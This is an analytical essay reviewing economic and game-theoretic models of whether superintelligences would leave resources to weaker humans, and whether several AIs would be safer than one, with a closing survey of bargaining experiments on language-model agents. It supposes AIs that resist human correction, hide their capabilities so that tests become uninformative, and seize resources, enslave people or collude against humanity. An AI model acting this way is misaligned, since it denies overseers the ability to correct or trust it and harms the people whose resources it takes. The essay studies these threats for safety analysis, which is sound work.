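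Suppose there are 100 units of energy. Superintelligence A can use 60 of them, superintelligence B can use 30 and people can use 5. A takes 60, B takes 30, and people get the 5 they can use. If A learned to use 70, people would get nothing. If A could use any amount, it would take all 100, and B would get nothing either.

The weak keep something only because the strong can be satisfied. Piccione and Rubinstein defend this assumption by pointing out that people can physically consume only so much. That is reasonable for people, but a superintelligence that turned energy into more copies of itself might never have enough.

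Differences in taste also help the weak. In one version of the model, each party can live in only one house. If the strongest prefers the house that everyone else likes least, its power does the others no harm. Similarly, a superintelligence that preferred to run its computers in the cold outer solar system might not want Earth.

A might still ruin Earth out of indifference. If it could get its 60 units equally well by covering either Mercury or Earth with solar panels, it would have no reason to choose Mercury. Piccione makes the point more generally that in production, the strongest may satisfy itself in a way that wastes what others could have used.

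*Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box* (Houba and Luttens, 2025) adds voluntary trade to the jungle. In its model, the stronger party can seize some things but not others, and both sides can usually still gain by trading after a seizure. The stronger party then does best by threatening seizure. For example, a superintelligence that could take people's land but not their skills might threaten to take the land unless they worked for it on poor terms. The model does not guarantee that the weaker party keeps anything, because an outcome in which the stronger party owns everything is also stable.

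### Why a thief might leave something behind

The jungle model has no later periods, so the strong lose nothing by taking too much. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) considers a superintelligence that cares nothing for people but wants the zinc they produce in every period. If people can punish theft, and are better off punishing it than tolerating it, the superintelligence will buy the zinc. Thompson then asks what happens when punishment no longer works.

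In one of his models, several superintelligences each control a territory and cannot steal from the others. If one takes everything from the people in its territory, they move some of their production to a rival's, so it may settle for less.

Let S be what the superintelligence gets in one period by taking everything, T what it gets in every period if it takes a moderate amount, and s what it gets in each later period after taking everything once. With a discount factor of δ, restraint is worth T/(1 − δ), and taking everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good if

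T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives T ≥ S − δS + δs, which is the same as

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The left side is the discounted loss of future income, and the right side is the immediate gain from taking everything. If S = 10, T = 4 and s = 2, then δ must be at least 6/8 = 0.75.

| Discount factor | Take 4 every period | Take 10 now and 2 in each later period |
|---|---|---|
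| 0.5 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 28 |

This protection fails if the rivals agree not to compete for people, or if people have no way to move. A lesser AI could move more easily, by copying itself to a rival's computers in minutes. But if its old host kept a copy, the host would lose nothing when the AI left, and so would have no reason to treat it well.

Suppose instead that a single superintelligence rules everyone and nobody can leave. Thompson finds that the same condition applies, for a different reason. People who have lost everything have little incentive to produce more, so income falls to s after the first theft. A patient ruler would rather collect a tax low enough to keep work worthwhile. Thompson borrows this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure autocrat benefits when the people he robs prosper. The ruler might promise to limit its taxes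 if that encouraged people to produce more.

Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. He warns that building AIs to care only about the short term, which some researchers suggest to keep them from seeking power, could make a powerful AI more likely to take everything at once.

The same reasoning allows slavery. As Thompson acknowledges, a superintelligence that owned people would give them food, healthcare and education only to the extent that this increased what it could extract from them.

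In his last model, the superintelligence has no long-term stake either, because it has only one opportunity to take from people, perhaps because several others might take the same zinc tomorrow. People respond by producing only enough to live on, since nobody can steal zinc they haven't produced. The superintelligence can ignore them, which is worth I to it, or pay in advance for zinc worth E that they will deliver later. If β is its discount factor for the time until delivery, it pays when βE ≥ I. With E = 8 and I = 5, β must be at least 0.625. People deliver what they owe because the superintelligence would otherwise take whatever they had.

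Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three things at once: people cannot punish theft, cannot leave, and face an impatient superintelligence. But under his condition, restraint can be better only if T is greater than s, however patient the superintelligence is. Suppose it could run the mines with its own machines and get 5 a period without people. Taking everything would then bring in 10 at once and 5 in each later period, whereas taxing would bring in only 4 a period.

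If the machines are expensive, patience can even endanger people, because a patient superintelligence is more willing than an impatient one to pay for machines that replace them. Suppose the machines cost 20 to build and produce 6 a period from the next period on. With a discount factor of 0.8, taxing people is worth 20 and replacing them is worth 10 − 20 + 0.8 × 6/0.2 = 14, so the superintelligence keeps them. With a discount factor of 0.9, taxing them is worth 40 and replacing them is worth 44, so it replaces them.

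### When the strong no longer need the weak

Mohseni's analysis centres on this dependence. In his model, people and an AI divide all resources. If people get a share x and cooperate, the AI produces an amount proportional to 1 − x. If they don't cooperate, the AI keeps all the resources but produces only a fraction θ of its full output. An AI that doesn't care about people will therefore agree to the division only if 1 − x is greater than θ, so the most it will give them is 1 − θ.

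The share of resources people need depends on how productively they can use them. If AI makes resources in people's hands ten times as productive, a tenth of the total gives them as much as they had before AI, when they held everything. Assuming that a tenth is also enough to keep them working, trade can leave both sides better off only while θ, the share of its output that the AI can produce without people, is below 0.9. From that point on, the AI would accept no deal that restores people's earlier position.

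This condition does not depend on the AI's overall capability. An AI a million times as productive as today's would still have reason to pay people well if it would lose half its output without them. But Mohseni expects more capable AIs to depend less on people, as they learn to do every kind of work and robots take over the supply of chips and electricity.

Even an AI that depends fully on people might not give them a good deal. Suppose that people can keep working with only a twentieth of the resources, and that failed talks would cost them half of their earlier welfare. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give them just that twentieth. By Mohseni's formula, their welfare would be about 0.39, compared with 0.63 before AI. They would still accept, because failed talks would leave them with only 0.32.

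People could also gain leverage from the ability to do damage. If they could destroy output equal to a fraction γ of the AI's maximum, it would be willing to give them up to 1 − θ + γ. A completely independent AI would therefore leave them a tenth only if they could destroy more than a tenth of what it could produce. Destroying 5 units would eliminate a fifth of an AI's output if it produced 25 units, but only a hundredth if it produced 500. The AI would also prefer having no people to giving them a share of its output so that they don't attack it.

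Mohseni gives two examples of partners that disappeared once they were no longer useful. Most of the horses and mules in the United States vanished after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. A microbe called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion, a structure that most complex cells depend on, after it acquired another way to do the mitochondrion's job. Other mitochondria have lasted, but most of their genes have moved to the host cell's nucleus, which controls them.

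Thompson and Mohseni disagree more about what people will still be able to supply than about logic. Thompson suggests that a superintelligence could leave mining to people even if it were better at mining, because its own time would be more valuable elsewhere. Economists call this comparative advantage. Mohseni replies that people's contribution must also be worth more than the resources they need. If they add 3% to the AI's output but need 10% of the resources, the AI does better without them. He cites the economics writer Noah Smith, who defends comparative advantage but accepts that if energy can be turned into more computing, it might make economic sense to starve people and use the energy for AI.

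People may also struggle to tell when they are about to lose their leverage. While they can still stop the development of more independent AI, they could demand a binding promise about later terms. But if they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, every such AI that wants to continue has a reason to hide its ability. Mohseni shows that an AI can have this reason whether or not it cares about people, so test results may stop being informative just when people need them. He recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AIs need still depends on people, in addition to measuring what AIs can do.

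### Rival buyers, cheap upkeep and being left alone

Several superintelligences might compete for people's help. That competition would raise what people get, but only up to what their help is worth. If AIs can produce 95% of their output without people, the highest bid will give people 5% of the resources, half of what they need in the example.

Competition among people can remove even that, because groups that can supply the same thing undercut each other until each gets no more than it would without a deal. This also weakens Thompson's demand for payment in advance, since a hungry group might accept less than its neighbours would. But a small group that controlled all the chip factories could keep its leverage until AIs were almost independent, and most people might then depend on how that group treated them.

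Another hope is that supporting people will take only a tiny share of resources. If AI makes resources in people's hands a thousand times as productive, they need only a thousandth of the total to be as well off as before. Mohseni accepts this but notes that the small size of the share doesn't give an AI a reason to leave it to them. An AI that neither needs people nor cares about them still gains slightly by taking the last thousandth.

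A superintelligence might ignore people if it wanted nothing they had, and Mohseni agrees that they would then keep their earlier standard of living. They could go on trading with each other. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) even finds that weaker agents may prefer this. In its model, money spent on a stronger agent's products may not come back, so with two agents, buying makes sense only if each dollar brings at least twice the benefit it would bring at home. When some agents are much more powerful than others, the weaker ones may buy nothing from the stronger ones.

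People can live apart from a superintelligence only if it leaves them enough land and energy. It could take both without violence by outbidding them, or warm the planet with waste heat from its computers. Thompson suggests that people could pay an indifferent superintelligence to do less damage, but this would be very hard if they had nothing it wanted.

### Would shared law protect people?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people should care less about what powerful AIs want than about whether they obey the law. His 2009 essay *Prefer Law to Values* compares the arrival of vastly superior AIs to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees need the locals to respect their property, but not to share their values or want their labour. If AIs used the same law with people as among themselves, people could live comfortably on income from their property.

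A small share of all property could be enough. Suppose people and AIs each start with half of everything, and all property earns 10% a period. If people spend all their income and AIs reinvest all of theirs, people will own only about 0.007% of the total after 100 periods. They will still be as rich as at the start, provided the AIs continue to recognise their ownership.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* examines when AIs would have a reason not to steal. At first sight, an AI gains by stealing property if its value to the AI, minus the cost of stealing it, is greater than the value to the AI of what the owner would produce with it. If a farm is worth 100 to an AI and its owner produces goods worth 60 to the AI, the AI gains by stealing the farm if the theft costs less than 40. Better robots would make the farm more valuable to the AI and the owner less useful. Law can prevent theft only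 by making it more expensive, so somebody has to enforce the law or AIs must have other reasons to obey it.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, want to use legal rights to give AIs a reason not to go to war with humanity. They argue that AIs with roughly human abilities and goals that people don't share would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma with humanity, in which each side's best move is to disempower the other. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI could then make gains from many small trades that it would lose by going to war. A right not to be needlessly harmed would do much less to prevent war, because it would give the AI nothing to trade.

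In a 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast (episode 44), Salib adds that even without trade, dividing the available resources would be better than war because, as in the bargaining model of war, fighting destroys some of what the two sides could divide. But if a superintelligence could defeat people with almost no losses, it would gain little by sharing with them instead. Mohseni notes that Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AIs, which might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them.

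Mohseni argues that a law that still binds such an AI only moves the problem to whoever enforces it. If the enforcer is another AI, people depend on whether that AI cares about them. If the constraint is built into the AI itself, it is a kind of alignment. This is a fair objection to law as a complete solution, but Mohseni may underrate what a shared law could do among several superintelligences. They might need courts and property records to avoid fighting each other. If an AI had bought a mine from a person, cancelling every human property title could cast doubt on the AI's own title to the mine.

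They could solve that problem by agreeing to respect all property titles that AIs held on a certain date and to cancel the rest. Law would then keep the peace among superintelligences without protecting anyone else. Whether it also protected people would depend on how hard it was to separate their claims from those of the AIs.

### The fear of being next

Hanson gives a reason why the strong might not want to make that separation. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he asks why short people don't kill all the tall people and take their property. One reason is that the survivors would then have to worry about which group might be next. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive applies the same reasoning to AIs. Even when theft is easy, anyone who owns property has a reason to oppose it, because they could be robbed too.

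The less people own, the more easily this fear outweighs the gain from taking it. Suppose an AI owns 100 units and could take the 0.01 units that people own. It should leave people alone if the theft would raise its risk of losing everything by more than 0.01 percentage points. If people owned 10 units, the theft would have to raise that risk by more than 10 percentage points before the AI did better by leaving them alone.

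However, the strong may be confident that the thefts will stop with people. In the coalition model, superintelligences with strengths of 3, 4 and 5 are safe from each other because the weaker partner in any attack would be the next victim. People have almost no strength, so robbing them would not disturb this balance. Human societies have often protected the property of citizens while taking that of foreigners. An AI might feel no more threatened by the seizure of human property than people feel by the fate of farm animals.

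Hanson's example also relies on short and tall people living together and sharing friends. He says violence is more common between groups that live apart. If AIs traded mainly with other AIs, they could attack people without disrupting much that they valued.

Lesser AIs might benefit more than people from the fear of precedent. People are easy to tell apart from machines, so no superintelligence has to worry that a rule allowing the strong to take from people would be applied to it. But there may be no clear line between a superintelligence and a slightly weaker one. If the strongest could take from every AI with less than half its strength, a superintelligence that was growing slowly might soon become a target. It would therefore have reason to support a rule protecting weak AIs, and people would benefit if the rule covered them too.

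### Powers that nobody has seen

The strongest superintelligence on Earth might still fear something stronger elsewhere. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) uses "cosmic host" to mean whatever entity or group of entities has the most influence over everything that exists. It might consist of advanced alien civilisations, superintelligences, gods, or beings running our world as a computer simulation. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite or extremely large and would then almost certainly contain other advanced civilisations.

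Members of the host might have norms about how others should behave. They could punish a superintelligence for breaking them if they already controlled its world or met it later. Even if they could never reach it, they might predict what it would do and respond in places they did control. For example, if a superintelligence wanted gardens throughout the universe, a distant power could choose to plant some only if it predicted that the superintelligence would respect certain norms.

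Bostrom argues that people have moral as well as prudential reasons to build AIs that respect such norms, just as a visitor should normally follow a host's house rules even if they seem odd. He also thinks other civilisations might know more about morality than people do. A superintelligence that thought this way might be less willing to treat its strength as permission to do whatever it liked.

A superintelligence might not conclude that it should protect people, though. Bostrom lists several ways in which cosmic norms might weigh competing interests, including giving one vote to each individual, one vote to each unit of energy, or more votes to more powerful civilisations. Only some of these would help the weak. Suppose a superintelligence saw a one in 1,000 chance that some unseen power would punish it for harming people by taking everything it had. That would justify giving people up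 to a thousandth of its resources. But if it saw an equal chance of the same punishment from another power for wasting resources on people, the two risks would cancel out.

*What can we say about the cosmic host* sets out the five assumptions behind Bostrom's argument. Advanced civilisations must be rational in a sense that applies to all of them. Some must be able to coordinate across enormous distances and have stable preferences about the whole universe. Those preferences must give others a reason to comply, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each assumption had an 80% chance of being true given the others, the chance that all five are true would be about a third.

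The essay also questions whether every rule of the strong is a norm. A norm lasts because many parties expect each other to follow it. If a rule holds only because a stronger party can impose it with almost no effort, the essay calls it domination. A superintelligence that obeyed such a rule would be acting as the weak do in the jungle, and the rule might not require it to spare anyone weaker.

### If similar minds choose alike

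A superintelligence could also have a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on anyone watching it. Two identical programs in a prisoner's dilemma will make the same choice, so each may do better by cooperating, even if it can't affect the other's choice. Evidential cooperation in large worlds extends this idea to distant agents that reason in similar ways. *What can we say about the cosmic host* explains that this cooperation involves no exchange, and that agents have more reason to cooperate the more similar they are.

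Suppose a superintelligence could increase its wealth by 0.01% by robbing people, and thinks there is a 1% chance that a stronger superintelligence will one day be able to take everything it has. Its restraint would be evidence that similar minds also show restraint. If that evidence made it more than one percentage point more likely that the stronger one would spare it, it could expect to end up with more wealth by not robbing people.

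This works only for an AI that treats its own choices as evidence about what others will do. An AI that counts only what its choices cause would ignore that evidence, because robbing people would not make the stronger power any more dangerous. The evidence might also be weak if the superintelligences have very different designs.

Most importantly, similar minds might settle on the narrower rule of sparing only other superintelligences. A superintelligence that hopes stronger powers will spare it could follow that rule and still rob people. The argument favours people only if the stronger powers are likely to see the gap between themselves and the superintelligence as similar to the gap between it and people.

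### Plain care for others

All these reasons could fail with an AI that was sure it had nothing to fear and nothing to gain from the weak. It would then leave them something only if it cared about them or was already satisfied.

Mohseni calculates how much an AI would have to care about people for them to keep the standard of living they had before AI. The AI gives weight α to people's welfare and 1 − α to its own goal, which it can always pursue further with more resources. Suppose that it doesn't need people, has all the bargaining power, and can produce κ units of its goal from all the resources. If resources are ten times as productive in people's hands as they were before AI, people keep their earlier standard of living only if α is greater than κ/(κ + 3.7). This threshold is about 0.73 for κ = 10, 0.96 for κ = 100 and 0.996 for κ = 1,000. The exact values depend on the units used to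 measure the AI's goal and people's welfare, but in any fixed units the threshold approaches 1 as κ grows.

The required weight grows because a more capable AI gives up more of its goal with every unit it leaves to people. If people's productivity grows just as fast, the weight stays at 0.73, whether both are at 100 or both are at 1,000. The weight also stops growing if the AI can satisfy its goal. Such an AI would resemble A in the case where A could use only 60 units of energy, and a slight concern for people would be enough to make it build its solar panels on Mercury instead of Earth.

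Developers might also train an AI to improve a measure of welfare, such as reported happiness, that only partly reflects how people are doing. If only half of the measure responds to people's actual welfare, an AI with α = 0.9 treats them no better than one with α = 0.82 that cares about their welfare directly. Competition could make caring AIs rarer, unless the penalties for neglecting people outweigh what caring AIs give away.

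Finally, people may want to be able to correct the AI as well as live comfortably. Mohseni finds that even an AI with a limited goal would then need to care about them to some extent, because a correction could stop it from achieving that goal. Suppose people value control and material comfort equally, and the AI would fully achieve its goal if they left it alone. For the AI to accept their full control, α would have to be at least 0.17 if that control gave them a 10% chance of correcting it, and at least 0.5 if the chance were 50%. An AI that cared less might still give people everything they could consume, but it would not let them change what it did.

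## Would people be safer with several superintelligences than with one?

People who couldn't defend themselves might still be safe if one of the superintelligences cared about them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think this makes several superintelligences safer than one. In their thought experiment, each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, which means its values match humanity's. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that it is aligned, whereas if a large number survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned.

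### A chance of everything or a share for certain

The argument works best when there are very many AIs. If each AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, independent of the others, the chance that at least one of n AIs is aligned is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That is 41% for five AIs and 88% for 20, and it takes 44 to reach 99%. Only a handful of companies are close to the front today, so people could easily end up with several superintelligences, none of them aligned.

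Having more AIs also doesn't increase the share people can expect on average. If all AIs control equal shares of the world's resources, the aligned ones will control an average of a tenth, whether there is one AI or a thousand. But with a thousand, people can be almost sure of getting roughly that tenth. A tenth of the Sun's output is about two trillion times as much energy as people use today, so most people would surely prefer it to a 10% chance of everything.

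Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that people might have some influence even if most of the AIs were not aligned, as small states do by joining coalitions. But their conclusion is tentative, and they accept that people could die as bystanders if the superintelligences kept fighting, and that gambling on a single AI might then be safer.

### Learning from the first mistakes

Millidge gives a different reason to prefer several superintelligences. If the first one takes control of everything, its developers have only one attempt at aligning it. Otherwise, a badly aligned AI need not be a catastrophe, because later ones may be better aligned and soon overtake it. Millidge thinks researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, if they had never seen it or its predecessors. But a few years of trial and error with earlier models produced methods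 that work reasonably well.

Learning of this kind could help a lot. Suppose the first of five AIs has a 10% chance of being aligned, and the chance rises by ten percentage points with each later one. The chance that at least one is aligned would then be 85%, compared with 41% if all five had a 10% chance. Developers would also have less reason to cut corners, since coming second would no longer mean losing everything.

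However, people can learn only from failures that they notice and survive. They would learn nothing from a superintelligence that hid its goals, and a misaligned one that already controlled much of the world's computing power might prevent better ones from catching up. Millidge also points out that protections that stop a misaligned AI from taking over will prevent an aligned AI from removing its misaligned rivals.

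### The danger of concentrated power

In *Plural AI*, Naam (2026) argues that the greatest risk is concentrated power and that broad access to AI makes the world safer. Naam, a technologist and novelist who grew up hearing family stories of dictatorship in Egypt, considers AI more like the printing press than like nuclear weapons. He recalls that Pope Alexander VI demanded full control over printing in 1501, and thinks the pope's real fear was for the Church. To prevent a monopoly, Naam wants competing companies and models that anyone can download. He also wants developers to use each other's AIs to check their own.

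In an essay from July 2026, Naam puts the burden of proof on those who prefer a single power. He argues that their fear of runaway AI is based on thought experiments, while more than a century of history supports the fear of concentrated power. A reader replied that diversity isn't automatically good, and asked people to imagine a world with a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

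The history Naam relies on is about people ruling other people. It is a good reason to spread control over AIs that obey their owners, because a small group with the only powerful AI could become a tyranny, but it is much weaker evidence about AIs that obey nobody. Naam said he would change his mind if he believed that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". Many of his opponents believe this, so much of their disagreement is about how dangerous one AI could be.

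Trying to create a single power may be dangerous even if the result would be safe. The Foresight Institute's book chapter *Welcome New Players* warns that countries with nuclear weapons might attack first if they thought a rival was about to take over the world with AI. They might do so even if such a takeover was impossible. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that an organisation with ultimate power would attract ruthless people and would test its AI less thoroughly than a field of competitors would.

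Foresight Institute recommends extending the checks and balances of the US Constitution to AIs. The Constitution gives officials limited powers and sets institutions against each other, so that no one can easily become a tyrant. But this works partly because no official can run a country alone, and because large conspiracies are hard to organise. An AI that could copy itself might not need human partners, and several AIs might act together much more easily than politicians can.

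In a London speech reported in the Rational Optimist Society's *Ridley*, the science writer Matt Ridley said he expects an ecosystem of AIs that keep each other in check, just as neither viruses nor great white sharks have taken over the world. This is only partly reassuring, because competition in nature may stop one species from taking over, but it doesn't protect any particular species, and most species that ever lived are extinct.

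### Would the same mistake affect every AI?

The figures of 41% and 88% assume that one developer's failure to align its AI doesn't make another's more likely. But success may depend mainly on how hard alignment is, and then nearly all developers will succeed or nearly all will fail. In the most extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all the AIs are aligned and a 90% chance that none are, so people are no better off with 50 AIs than with one. The middle column of the table assumes a 50% chance of this extreme case and a 50% chance that the AIs' outcomes are independent.

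| Number of AIs | Chance of at least one ally if independent | If there is a 50% chance of a shared fate | If they always share one fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% | 10% |
| 50 | 99% | 55% | 10% |

How strongly failures are correlated depends on what causes them. A programming error at one company might affect only that company's AI. But if every developer's training favours AIs that tell people what they want to hear, all the AIs will have the same flaw. Developers use similar methods and sometimes train models on rival models' outputs, so the correlation is probably fairly strong.

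Even a weak correlation between superintelligences' betrayals can remove most of the safety gained by having several. In *Alignment with Awakening*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, the AI safety researcher known as davidad proposes a council of five to 31 centres of power, so that no single traitor matters. Its members would differ in their instructions, cultures and model weights. Suppose a council of five decides by majority vote and each member has a 1 in 1,000 chance of betraying people. If the betrayals are independent, the chance that at least three members betray people at once is about 1 in 100 million. If 1% of each member's betrayals come from a flaw that all five share, the chance is about 1 in 100,000, a thousand times higher.

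Making AIs more different would reduce the correlation in whether they are aligned, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that it could also make it harder to align them all with one method. Suppose there is a 30% chance that all five copies of a well-tested design are aligned and a 70% chance that none are, while five different designs each have an independent 10% chance. The different designs are more likely to include at least one aligned AI (41% versus 30%). But if people need at least three, the copies are much more likely to provide them (30% versus 0.9%).

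### How many allies would be enough?

How many allies people need depends largely on whether attack or defence is easier. If defence is much easier, one aligned superintelligence might be able to protect people from all the others. If attack is much easier, any misaligned one might be able to kill everyone, so people would be safe only if every AI was aligned. The next table shows how likely people are to have enough allies among five independent AIs.

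| Each AI's chance of being aligned | Only one AI exists | Five AIs, one ally is enough | Five AIs, three allies needed | Five AIs, all must be aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 50% | 3% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.999% | 99% | 59% |

If each AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, as in the thought experiment, five AIs are safer than one only if a single ally is enough. If people needed two allies, their chance of having them would be about 8%, slightly worse than the 10% chance with a single AI. When people need a majority, having several AIs helps if each has a better than 50% chance of being aligned and hurts if that chance is below 50%.

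This creates a problem for the case for several superintelligences. Under the Lag-Attack-Defense model, several powers are most likely to survive if defence is quick, which is also when one ally could do the most good. But several might also survive when attack is easy, if they emerged at almost the same time. The last column of the table would then apply.

### An alliance that leaves people out

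Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) predicts that 20 superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other but not with humanity. They could base their agreements on reading each other's code, and might eventually merge their goals. People could not take part, because they cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. The AIs' different goals would not prevent such an alliance, since they could divide whatever they took from people.

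The alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis argues that it would be enough for the AIs to be able to negotiate with each other much faster and more precisely than with people, even if they couldn't read each other's code. In Ruthenis's example, a tribe tries to play two colonial powers off against each other. The powers hate each other, but they meet far more often than either meets the tribe, so each soon learns of the tribe's offers and makes a better one.

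Suppose that people offer to help superintelligence A take 10 units from superintelligence B, and that B would lose 15 units in the resulting fight. B can give A 12 units to refuse the offer. A is then 2 units better off than if it had accepted, and B is 3 units better off than if it had been attacked. People get nothing, and they could outbid B only if they had something else that A wanted.

Rivalry between strong powers has protected some weaker peoples but not others. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, rival European powers agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa with no African representatives present. Siam, now Thailand, stayed independent between the British and French empires, partly because both wanted a buffer between their colonies, but it had to give up a lot of territory. A weak party can sometimes survive between rivals, and is more likely to if they have a reason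 to want it there.

Yudkowsky and Ruthenis describe a case where no superintelligence cares about people. The 10% argument is about the chance that at least one does. An aligned superintelligence could read the others' code, negotiate at their speed and insist on terms for people. So superintelligences that can exclude people from an agreement are most dangerous when people have no ally among them.

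People with a superintelligent ally would get only what that ally could bargain for. Suppose the ally has a tenth of the total strength and the others are united against it. If each side's share of the resources matches its chance of winning a war, the ally would get 10% with a decisiveness of 1, but only about 1.2% with a decisiveness of 2. Even 1.2% of the Sun's output is more than 200 billion times the energy people use today. A small share would therefore be enough for people to live very well, provided that the other powers kept to the agreement and the ally had understood what people wanted before the terms became permanent.

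If one superintelligence is an ally of people, the others might prefer to remove it. Suppose the ally has a strength of 1 and two misaligned superintelligences have 4.5 each. In the coalition model without binding promises, the two can remove the ally and then live together safely, because they are equally strong. If they had strengths of 4.8 and 4.2 instead, the weaker one would refuse to join the attack, since the stronger one would remove it next. People's safety could thus depend on a small difference in strength between the two misaligned AIs.

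Binding promises would change this result in people's favour. If the ally joined one of the two misaligned systems with 4.5 units each, together they would have 5.5 of the 10 units, a majority. With shares proportional to strength, the misaligned partner would get 82% of everything, compared with 50% if it joined the other misaligned system. Both misaligned systems would therefore want the ally as a partner. The ability to make binding agreements might then protect people, although it could shut them out if they had no ally.

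### Wars and harm that nobody intends

A war between superintelligences could kill people even if neither side was trying to. An AI with backups might accept damage that people could not survive.

Suppose each superintelligence independently has a 10% chance of being an ally to people. With 20 of them, the chance of at least one ally is 88%. If there is also a 1% risk each year of a war that kills everyone, then after about 216 years the chance that people are still alive and have an ally falls below the 10% chance of an ally with a single AI. If the risk of war starts at 1% but falls by a twentieth each year, the chance never falls below about 72%. The case for several superintelligences therefore depends heavily on whether they can make a lasting peace.

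In 2021, Critch described a failure that could happen without a war or an AI that wants to hurt anyone. In his scenario, companies hand their management over to AIs one after another, because automated companies are faster and cheaper. These companies trade more and more with each other, until people can no longer understand or stop what the companies are doing. Resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, gradually run out. Replacing the AI at one company would not help, because its competitors would take over its business and continue as before.

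To see how this could happen, imagine 100 companies that can each earn 1 extra unit by polluting. Each company's pollution costs every company, including itself, 0.02 units. Whatever the others do, a company is 0.98 units better off if it pollutes than if it doesn't. But if all 100 pollute, each earns 1 extra unit, loses 2, and ends up worse off than if none had.

One objection is that AIs that really served their owners would warn them about this and help them agree on limits. That seems right if the owners can still change course and can enforce an agreement. Critch's scenario is most plausible when the AIs pursue something narrower, such as production, or when any company that slows down goes bankrupt before the others agree to do the same. Naam's test would not detect this danger, because no AI in the scenario could cause extinction by itself.

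Yudkowsky fears that superintelligences will cooperate too well and Critch fears that they won't cooperate well enough, but both could be right about the same world. Superintelligences might agree to divide up everything people own and still fail to agree to keep the air breathable, especially if they don't need air themselves. Aligned AIs would have a reason to agree to protect the air, but they would also need enough power to enforce the agreement.

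### Does it follow that more companies should build superintelligence?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer several superintelligences to one, but they don't conclude that more projects to build them would be better. More projects would probably narrow the gaps between rivals and make a single winner less likely. They would also make it harder for humanity to avoid the risk more directly, by deciding not to build such systems or by detecting and disabling a dangerous one.

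They are more confident about measures that would help however many superintelligences emerge, such as building AIs that are content with limited resources. Automated tools that repair software flaws would protect people from a misaligned AI and also protect AIs from each other. But a reader of their draft asked why a company careless enough to build an unfriendly AI would adopt such safeguards. This objection applies less to the repair tools, because power companies, hospitals and governments could use them to protect themselves without that company's help.

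## What do experiments with present AI agents show?

Researchers can put today's AI agents in situations like those superintelligences might face, since they can't observe superintelligences directly. These agents are mostly language models with a budget to spend or a game to win. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 test how they bargain, whether they cooperate over repeated meetings, how they use threats, and what they do when they can read each other's code.

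### Do stronger models get better terms?

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), copies of the company's model Claude bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees, who gave instructions beforehand and could not step in. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the owners then exchanged the goods. Anthropic also ran three trial markets alongside the real one. In two of them, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5.

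Anthropic estimates that, for the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was $20, so which side had the stronger model could change the price by about a quarter, or $5. People didn't notice the difference, and on a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference. But these were volunteers trading with colleagues, and both models came from one developer, so the size of the gap may not carry over to real competitors.

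*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found a similar pattern among Qwen models, where those with more parameters got better deals as both buyers and sellers. But specialised training can outweigh size. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model with 30 billion parameters that was rewarded in training for good bargains captured more than twice as much of the gains from trade as leading models such as GPT-5.4.

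General ability is an imperfect guide partly because current models make poor use of what they know. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave some agents information about the other side's preferences. These agents understood it early and accurately, but didn't reliably get better terms. The final deals depended heavily on the opening offers, which play no part in Nash's solution.

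Private information also caused trouble, mostly by slowing agreement. In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time but averaged 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 for ideally rational bargainers. After losses from delay, the agents kept 66% of the possible gains, compared with 96% for the rational bargainers. Between superintelligences, such delays could be dangerous. If every round carried a 5% risk of accidental war, the agents would face a total risk of about 14%, compared with 6% for the rational bargainers.

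A party that can only ask does much worse than one that can bargain. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,049 games in which one agent held $100 and was told to keep as much as it could, while another tried to raise money for a cause. The asker could appeal to emotion or logic but could not threaten. Fifteen agents played both roles against each other. Which agent held the money explained 47% of the variation in the amount given, and which agent asked explained 2%. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22% and 4%. Appeals for one named person raised about as much as appeals for a group in crisis.

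The askers had no leverage, much like people facing a superintelligence that doesn't need them, so the result depended mainly on the holder's character. Training could change that character. Sadab and colleagues trained a small model on 8,000 conversations in which the assistant always did the persuading. As a holder, it then gave away 84% of its money instead of 12%, although nothing in the training was meant to make it generous. Training another small model to imitate two holders that never lost a game cut its loss rate from 95% to 1%. If a superintelligence's generosity were this easy to change by accident, it would be unwise to depend on it.

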